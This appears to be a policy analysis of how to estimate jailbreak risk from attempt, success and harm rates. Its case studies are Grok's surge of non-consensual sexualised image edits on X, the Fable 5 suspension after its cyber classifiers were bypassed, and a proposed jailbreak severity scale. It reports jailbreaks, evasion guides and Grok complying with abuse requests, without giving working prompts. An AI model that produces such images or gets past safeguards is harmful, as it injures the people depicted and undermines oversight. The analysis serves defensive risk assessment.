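An analyst who doesn't know the harm rate among successes might use people's average propensity to do harm instead. If ten people in 1,000 have a 30% propensity and the rest have none, the average is 0.3%. Multiplying 1,000 attempts by the 5.55% success rate and this 0.3% average gives about 0.17 harms, roughly a tenth of the true figure.

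The harm rate should be averaged over the people who succeed, not everyone who tries, because malicious people make up 1% of those who try but nearly 11% of those who succeed. The correct rate is 1.8 harms divided by 55.5 successes, or 3.24%, and 1,000 × 5.55% × 3.24% gives 1.8 harms again.

If s is each person's chance of success and h is their chance of doing harm after a success, then:

average of (s × h) = average s × average h + covariance of s and h

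The covariance is positive when more dangerous people are also better at getting past the safeguards. In this example it accounts for 1.63 of the 1.8 harms. If the best jailbreakers were mostly harmless hobbyists, it would be negative, and multiplying the averages would overstate the harm.

Even the correct harm rate applies only to this mixture of people. If publicity brought in another 9,000 curious users, successes would rise to 505.5 but harms would stay at 1.8, so the harm rate would fall to 0.36%. An analyst who kept using 3.24% would predict about 16 harms. If publicity instead brought in ten more malicious users, harms would double to 3.6, but total attempts would rise by only 1%, too little for anyone to notice.

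### The surge in Grok's image editing

In a well-documented case from the winter of 2025–26, use of a model failure surged once it was easy to trigger and widely known. The case involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Users of the social network X could ask Grok's public account to alter pictures in other people's posts, and it would publish the results as replies.

The weakness was public long before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would undress women in pictures on X. In August, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, warned xAI that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited", according to Deepfake Watch. A button for editing existing images arrived in late December. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

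Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The daily average rose from about 35,000 to about 490,000, so a forecast based on the first period would have been too low by a factor of 14.

Estimates of how many images were sexualised vary with the definition and the dates. Conger and colleagues put the share at 41% or more, or at least 1.8 million images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, estimated 65%, or about three million images, including more than 23,000 of children. Its estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures made from text alone, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The researcher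 Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December and New Year's Day, and found that about 8,500 users had requested them, an average of just over two each. *Grok'd*, an analysis by CIR, a group that investigates online abuse, covers more than 1,600 requests from a single hour on 7 January. It found that prolific accounts produced a substantial share of the abuse, and that more than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording.

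The security view predicts this copying. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reports that users coached one another on what to ask. The requests and results were public, so each success also showed other people that the request worked and how to repeat it.

These counts are of images, not attempts, and the success rate may also have risen. Fortune (2026) reported that the problem grew when Grok apparently began granting many requests to alter other people's pictures. But a higher success rate could explain a fourteen-fold rise on its own only if Grok had previously granted no more than about 7% of requests, because the rate cannot exceed 100%. More attempts probably explain much of the increase.

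The published figures are not enough to calculate the success rate, because the counts of attempts must have missed a great many. Deepfake Watch reports that in ten minutes Reuters recorded 102 attempts to undress women, or about 600 an hour. CIR counted more requests per hour, but still only about a quarter of the number of images Oh counted per hour.

The cause of the surge is also unclear. The weakness had been public for seven months before the surge, so public knowledge alone was evidently not enough to cause it. The new button made the edits easier and Musk's post drew attention to them, but the button and the post came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

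### Why harm was nearly certain

Someone who gets forbidden advice about a weapon still needs materials, skill and time to cause harm. When Grok made a picture of a real person undressed without their consent, the picture itself was the harm, and Grok published it without further effort by the user. In Bouchaud's data, 95% of the messages that mentioned Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. The harm rate for such pictures was therefore close to 100%.

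Other tools could make similar pictures, so uplift, meaning how much Grok added beyond those tools, also matters. The uplift was probably large, because Grok was free and gave users an audience. The Star describes a 23-year-old student who found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photograph of her. She reported the images to X and never got a response.

The harm rate for all sexualised images was lower, by an unknown amount, because some images showed invented people and some users presumably altered photographs of themselves. Multiplying three million images by a harm rate of 100% would overstate the number of victims for this reason, and also because one person could be the subject of many images.

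### After the restrictions

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. In mid-January the company said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. The account then did not respond to most requests for such images, but Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content privately in Grok's app and on its website.

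After the mid-January change, Reuters reporters posed as users and asked Grok for sexualised pictures of reporters at the agency, without the subjects' consent. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases, and in 29 of 43 later in the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every time, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok from 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

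Public activity therefore fell, but some users may have continued in private. The published data do not show how many did so and how many stopped. Casual users seem more likely to have stopped, because they now had to pay or go elsewhere. More determined users found ways around the limits, and on 9 January CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to identify two that people were using. Guides to evading the limits were still circulating publicly in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

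In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). If that is true, the company expected people to make more attempts once attempts were known to work.

### Reasons to expect a smaller response

The Grok case is a poor guide to attacks that require more work. Most users seem to have made a short, plain request, and they got what they wanted immediately. A jailbreak for help with a weapon is only the start of a long project, so many fewer people have a reason to copy it.

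People have shared jailbreaks on public websites since at least 2023, and no known wave of weapons attacks has followed. This is some evidence that publicity attracts mostly curious users, though the models of 2023 could give an attacker much less help than today's. The absence of known attacks is also only weak evidence about attempts that failed or that nobody detected. In computer security, criminals have historically exploited only a small share of the software flaws that researchers disclose.

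Publicity helps developers as well as attackers. Every published prompt that GAO's investigators tried in spring 2026 failed. A published jailbreak may therefore produce many attempts but few successes if the developer acts quickly. Developers do not always do so, and Grok's weakness had been public for months when the surge began.

The number of attempts may also change slowly when the success rate falls, as appears to be the case for casual users in the WildChat logs. If these users don't notice a change in the success rate, it could be reasonable to assume that their number of attempts stays constant over a few months.

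Some attackers will use another tool instead of a newly published jailbreak, like the virology platform that turned to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse. Attempts may therefore fall on one service without falling overall. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared the number of posts on a 4chan forum with an estimate of how many there would have been without the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against nonconsensual sexual images. Posts rose significantly after the Act passed, and 86.1% of sampled posts asked for synthetic sexual images made without consent. A large deepfake website also closed in 2025, so some of the posters may have come from there.

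### Measurements that could settle it

Companies that run chatbots could test the security view by counting attempts at an attack before and after it becomes public. They would need to keep counting after the patch, because people who try the attack once it is blocked are also responding to its publication. They would also need to record how easy the attack was to use and when the patch took effect. Otherwise, several causes could explain the same surge, as with Grok.

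The count of attempts should separate types of user, ideally by what they had done before the disclosure. A rise from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 adds little harm if all the new users are just curious, but ten additional users who are both capable and malicious could double the harm. New accounts would be the hardest to classify, since they have no history and a banned attacker may have opened them.

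Small classification errors could create a false increase in malicious attempts. Suppose a company wrongly labels one curious user in 1,000 as malicious. With 990 curious users and ten malicious ones, it would count about 11 malicious users. If publicity brought in another 9,000 curious users, it would count about 20, although the real number had not changed. Someone would have to investigate the flagged accounts before concluding that malicious attempts had nearly doubled.

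The counts are also small. If a company normally sees ten malicious users a month, it will see 13 or more by chance about one month in five. A true increase of 30% would therefore be almost impossible to recognise after a single disclosure. Over 20 disclosures, the same increase would produce about 260 malicious users instead of 200, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. Companies would need to share their counts to collect that many cases quickly, and sharing would also help them see whether attackers had given up or moved to another company's model.

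## Which frequency safety decisions use: the Fable 5 suspension and written rules

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5, a leading AI model, offline after testers got answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic did not deny the failure, but argued that attackers could already get everything in those answers from weaker models. The officials and the company judged the same failure by different frequencies, and they had no agreed rule for which one to use.

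### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this extra caution a safety margin.

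Within days, researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June to raise concerns.

The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order arrived at about 5:30 pm, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). When Anthropic's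 chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order would in effect take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic then worked with several government agencies on a fix. The Commerce Department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

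### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's reasons in a 13 June post, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails that separate the public model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow, but Sacks thought one that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

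This is the simplest form of the security view. Sacks cited one confirmed success, without a success rate, and combined it with a high estimate of the damage the underlying model could do. The argument is reasonable if the bypass gives access to the model's harmful abilities.

Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because every model has some narrow jailbreaks. Franco's automated attacks on Fable 5, described earlier, support the point about jailbreaks. But the administration wasn't proposing to apply the standard to every model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to an official, other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they had not reached Mythos's level of ability. So far as officials stated a rule, it was to act on a working bypass only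 when the model behind the safeguards was unusually dangerous.

The reason in Lutnick's letter had more to do with who might make the attempt. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The news site Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group. According to Nolan, the suspicion was that the group had already used the jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware reports that it was suspected of getting access to Mythos. Only the first would be evidence of attempts to use the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter with it.

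A single suspected group does not establish an attempt rate, but officials might reasonably not need that rate when the suspect is a foreign intelligence service. Such a service has the skill to exploit what it gets and the patience to keep trying, so if it were using the bypass, the number of other users would hardly matter.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic based its defence on uplift. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, the company said that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Two weeks later it reported that, in further tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration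 of how to exploit one of them.

Uplift, as Brown and colleagues define it, depends on which tasks the testers choose, so a result of zero holds only for the tasks Anthropic tried. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. These may well have been easy tasks, on which almost any good model would do as well as Fable 5.

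Suppose that a jailbroken Fable 5 and a weaker model each find 95% of easy vulnerabilities, and that the weaker model finds none of the hard ones. The uplift on the easy set is zero whether the jailbroken Fable 5 finds 0% or 60% of the hard ones. Only a test on the hard ones could distinguish these two cases. Anthropic says that the bypass technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which is the relevant claim. But its posts do not describe a test of the technique on harder targets, so readers have to rely on the company's statement.

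Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and wrote its post, gave Anthropic some outside support. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with her and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Willison (2026) quotes an interview with The Atlantic in which she said Anthropic was not paying her. She thought Fable 5 had done what defenders need it to do, and that this should not count as a bypass. Her review is good evidence that Fable 5's answers were routine, but weaker evidence about other models, because she does not describe testing them herself.

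She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been right about defenders, since the new classifier interrupts more harmless coding. Whether the behaviour has been fixed depends on what counts as a fix, because a classifier that blocks one technique more than 99% of the time may do less well against variations of that technique.

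About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, they understood the government to be justifying the controls on the grounds that Fable 5 gave a unique "uplift", and replied that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. Their letter is therefore informed testimony about what rival models can do, but little evidence of how far this bypass went.

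Other important claims also depend on Anthropic's own statements. The company said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports from the model's system card that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations in hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. This second account is less reassuring, but it is compatible with the first because CNAS does not call the jailbreak universal.

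Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But the US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found the company's first changes not good enough. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be stronger than any rival's and still fall short of what an agency wants for an unusually capable model.

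### What neither side counted

The table shows what each side offered as evidence on the three frequencies.

| | Attempt rate | Success rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Suspected one China-linked group | One reported bypass, plus the government's own tests | Assumed to be high because of Mythos's abilities |
| Anthropic | Found no dangerous bypass in a review of usage | No universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of testing | Zero, because weaker models gave the same results |
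| Moussouris and the open letter | Nothing | Moussouris denied that it was a real bypass | Little or none, and the order harmed defenders |

Neither Anthropic's statements nor officials' reported accounts include the number of people who had tried the bypass. The nearest thing to a count came from an earlier dispute, which SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release. Anthropic denied it and said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

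Fable 5 had been available for only a few days by then, and Anthropic did not say how many conversations it had reviewed. Like any count from logs, the review could have missed rare or well-disguised cases.

Even a good estimate of the attempt rate would probably not have settled the argument, which depended on whether the bypass worked on tasks that other models could not do. Anthropic believed the harm rate was zero, which would make expected harm zero however many people tried the bypass. But if the bypass gave a foreign intelligence service Mythos's full abilities, even a single attempt would be unacceptable.

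Made-up numbers show how much the decision depended on whether the bypass reached Mythos-level abilities. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that it does. If it does, ten capable groups will use it each month, and one in five will cause a breach costing $500 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $50 million a month. If taking the model offline costs its users $200 million a month, the official should leave it running while the company works on a fix. At a 20% chance the two costs are equal, and at 100% the expected loss is $1 billion a month. Nobody could quickly have found out how many groups there were, but a few days of testing on hard targets could have greatly raised or lowered the 5% estimate.

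The fix reduced the success rate of one technique to below 1%. In the government's view, this made a dangerous model safer. By Anthropic's own account, the answers had never added any harm, so blocking them prevented no harm and inconvenienced some programmers. Anthropic made the change anyway, presumably because it could not get the model back online without it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

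After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below.

The person grading a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

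- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for answers at the level of an expert, or that greatly speed up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
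- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score.

The grader starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The company can raise this level if the total seems to understate the risk, but cannot lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output so dangerous that it requires a response, a weakness that the developer can't fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with others.

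That last reason partly addresses Cox's objection to adding up separate risks, because it accounts for how the danger of one weakness can depend on another. But the scale covers only combinations that increase the risk. Two jailbreaks that do the same job would still get separate scores, although fixing only one of them might not reduce the risk.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show that capability gain depends on what other tools can already do. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored highly for capability gain. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the model adds nothing.

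Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it decides what its classifiers should block. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. It considers finding vulnerabilities that those models can easily find low-risk, though it still blocks many such requests as part of the safety margin. An answer can therefore get past a classifier without Anthropic considering it dangerous, which is how Anthropic describes the Amazon case. A success rate can also fall without any change in the model, because some answers will stop counting as dangerous failures if rival models improve.

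### How the axes relate to the three frequencies

None of the four axes is a frequency, but each has a rough counterpart.

| Axis | Nearest frequency | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Harm rate | How many people who get an answer can use it |
| Breadth | Harm rate for attacks that need several steps | Which steps a real attacker would need help with |
| Ease of weaponization | Success rate | The share of tries that work |
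| Discoverability | Attempt rate | How many people want to try |

The rule about zero capability gain works like multiplying by zero. If a jailbreak adds no harm, it doesn't matter how often people use it. With a plain sum, a popular but useless jailbreak could be rated as serious.

Under the rule, scoring a 0 instead of a 1 can also change the rating greatly. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak with scores of 0, 4, 4 and 4 is CJS-0, while one with scores of 1, 4, 4 and 4 has 13 points out of 16. A grader who is unsure whether rival models can match an answer has to choose between the bottom of the scale and somewhere near the top. The floor does not stop a grader who wants a low rating, because the grader can lower the capability gain score instead of the final level.

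Discoverability is a poor substitute for counting attempts. The public had known for about seven months before the surge of winter 2025–26 that Grok would undress people in photographs. The discoverability score would already have been at its maximum, so it would not have predicted the surge or changed when Grok's daily image count rose fourteen-fold within days.

The Amazon technique is also hard to score. Anthropic gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero to one that a trusted tester keeps confidential. Before the news broke, a simple technique that only Amazon and a few others were known to have would have fitted both descriptions. A cautious grader would choose the full score, because someone else could find a simple technique independently and a zero would assume that nobody had.

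Adding the scores also gives different results from multiplying rates. Suppose two jailbreaks have the same capability gain and breadth. The first scores 3 for discoverability and 1 for ease of weaponization, and the second scores 1 and 3, so their totals are equal. Suppose each point of discoverability means ten times as many attempts, and each point of ease doubles the success rate. The first jailbreak then has 100 times as many attempts and a quarter of the success rate, so its expected harm is 25 times as high.

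Adding the scores would work if every point on every axis multiplied expected harm by the same factor, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind, since it calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit". But the scores are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without fixing the distance between them. To space the points properly, Anthropic would need data on how many attempts a public jailbreak attracts compared with an obscure one.

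Capability gain also depends partly on whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices. This makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks. But a jailbreak that gives thousands of novices mediocre help would score lower on this axis than one that speeds up the work of a few experts, even though it could do more total harm.

### Criticism and alternatives

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) welcomes the idea but warns against repeating the history of CVSS. For years, US agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although a score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The newsletter cites research in which fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity did no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity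 agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on these scores with a decision framework that considers more context.

Security specialists also developed the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It uses evidence from attacks that security companies have observed. According to Resilient Cyber, an organisation using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the effort CVSS would require. This is strong evidence that information about attempts helps people better decide which software flaws to fix first.

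A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be harder to build. Many security companies can observe attacks on software, but usually only the developer can see attempts to jailbreak its chatbot. Software flaws also have standard names and affect specific versions, so companies can pool their counts, whereas two companies might disagree about whether a reworded prompt is a new jailbreak.

Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is much more serious in a model that controls a company's computer systems than in a customer-service chatbot, but the CJS scale gives the technique one score for both. The author has some stake in this criticism, having helped found a rival scoring project at the security organisation OWASP, and recommends it as the most natural place for the work.

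On 26 June, CNAS proposed another four-part test for jailbreaks, based on their universality, their depth (whether they work for one reply or throughout a long agentic task), how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce them. Depth is useful to add because an attack that works for only one reply may not help with a long project. CNAS does not combine the results into a single score, so it avoids the problem of how to space the points. But it also uses the number of people who could try a jailbreak instead of the number who do.

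The two proposals differ more over who should judge. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. In the Fable 5 case, the agencies would have checked Anthropic's central claim without relying on Anthropic. The government's response would then depend on the risk, ranging from a patch to identity checks for users to cutting off public access.

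In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the CJS scale but object to companies grading jailbreaks of their own models. A company that has boasted about its safeguards has a reason to give low scores. They want an independent organisation to do the grading and to publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long each takes to fix. Both work with people who find jailbreaks, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so they know the problem first-hand and might also benefit from a solution. Their case is strongest for capability gain, where one low score can end the assessment.

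Their proposed statistics would not include the number of attempts. A table showing 12 severe jailbreaks in one model and three in another could mean that the first model is weaker, or that four times as many researchers tested it. Publishing the hours researchers spent testing each model would help distinguish these explanations.

### What company frameworks ask for

Many developers had written rules about severe risks before the Fable 5 suspension, but these mostly concern an earlier decision, whether a model needs safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes what its members' frameworks have in common. Each company identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model "could enable serious harm without them".

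The last three words make the trigger a judgment about a model without safeguards. This judgment corresponds to p_pre in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, and is close to a harm rate. A company can decide whether a model has crossed the threshold without knowing how many people would misuse it or how often its safeguards would fail.

That is a sensible way to decide whether a model needs safeguards. To decide how good the safeguards must be, the company also needs a success rate and some assumption about attempts. The method also doesn't determine how serious a later failure must be before the company withdraws the model. Everyone already agreed that Fable 5 needed safeguards because of its cyber abilities, and the dispute was about what should happen when one of them failed.

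In a section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic comes closer to the language of expected harm. It argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that some kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated. These are separate steps, much like the three frequencies, but Anthropic gives their probabilities in words, which are hard to combine. One reader might take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 20% and another 40%. If harm requires two independent steps that are each "somewhat unlikely", the first reader gets 4% and the second 16%.

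US law did not provide the missing rule in June. Lutnick issued the order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, citing the risk of "diversion" to foreign military intelligence. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how people generally use AI models. A member of Congress wrote in a letter on 18 June that the order raised important questions for the wider AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

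Lutnick withdrew the controls based on the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In principle, the risk of diversion depends on how likely a foreign agency is to try, how likely it is to succeed and what it would gain. His public statements did not say which of these had changed. It was most likely the chance of success, since Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, but other companies cannot tell from the decision how strong their own safeguards would have to be.

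Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials can test both before release. It has also promised to tell them about significant jailbreaks and share the resulting fixes. This should reduce the chance of another surprise, although officials will learn more about success rates and abilities than about attempts.

### Matching the frequency to the decision

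A developer deciding whether to release a model has no logs of its use, so it has to estimate the attempt rate from what is known about attackers and similar models. It can roughly measure the success rate and harm rate in tests. If the model adds no serious harm even without safeguards, the decision is easy. Otherwise, the developer has to multiply all three rates.

Recent attempts are more useful for deciding which known jailbreaks to patch first, because that decision compares risks that mostly already exist. A team can first set aside jailbreaks that provide no capability gain, then rank the rest by expected harm. It should not wait for attempts to appear in the logs before acting on a jailbreak that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using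 to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, so observed use affects the response even though it isn't one of the four axes. Under a good policy, a developer would also act immediately on a jailbreak that could cause such damage, even if nobody is known to have used it.

Withdrawing a model prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do with the tools still available, so its benefit depends most on the harm rate. It also takes the model away from everyone who uses it well, including people who repair vulnerabilities. Officials should therefore find out whether the bypass works on tasks that other models can't do before they withdraw a model, unless the possible damage is too great and too fast to wait.

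The attempt rate is most useful in monitoring, where a company is also best placed to measure it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses on its own traffic. After each reply, Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The first record gives a rough count of attempts, and the last helps to show how many succeeded. With Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Anthropic says that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

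A method that is good at finding cases can still be bad at estimating a rate, because false alarms outnumber real cases when misuse is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. If the false-positive rate was 1% but the company believed it was 0.9%, it would estimate that 0.14% of conversations were harmful, 14 times the true share. To correct this, people would have to check a random sample of the flagged conversations. They would also need to check some unflagged ones, because the 78% measures agreement with another AI classifier, which may miss the same disguised requests.

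Public reporting has to serve readers with different purposes. A single severity score is convenient for ranking jailbreaks, but nobody can recover the number of attempts or the success rate from it. If companies publish these figures separately, a government can make its own assumption about attackers, and a researcher can check whether last year's forecast of attempts was right. Some details, such as which techniques still work, would help attackers, so companies would have to publish totals by type of harm and delay some totals until they had fixed the problem.

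| Decision | Frequency it needs most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | All three, multiplied | There are no logs yet, and a low value for one factor can offset a high value for another |
| Which jailbreak to patch first | Harm rate to screen, then expected harm | Jailbreaks that add nothing can wait, and those that could cause a catastrophe should not wait for attempts |
| Whether to withdraw a model | Harm rate on tasks that other models can't do | Withdrawal prevents only the harm that attackers can't cause by other means |
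| How much to spend on monitoring, and where | Attempt rate, by type of harm and user | Reviewers need to know where dangerous people are trying and how many false alarms to expect |
| What to report publicly | Each frequency separately, with its unit and the number of cases | Readers cannot recover the separate rates from a combined score |
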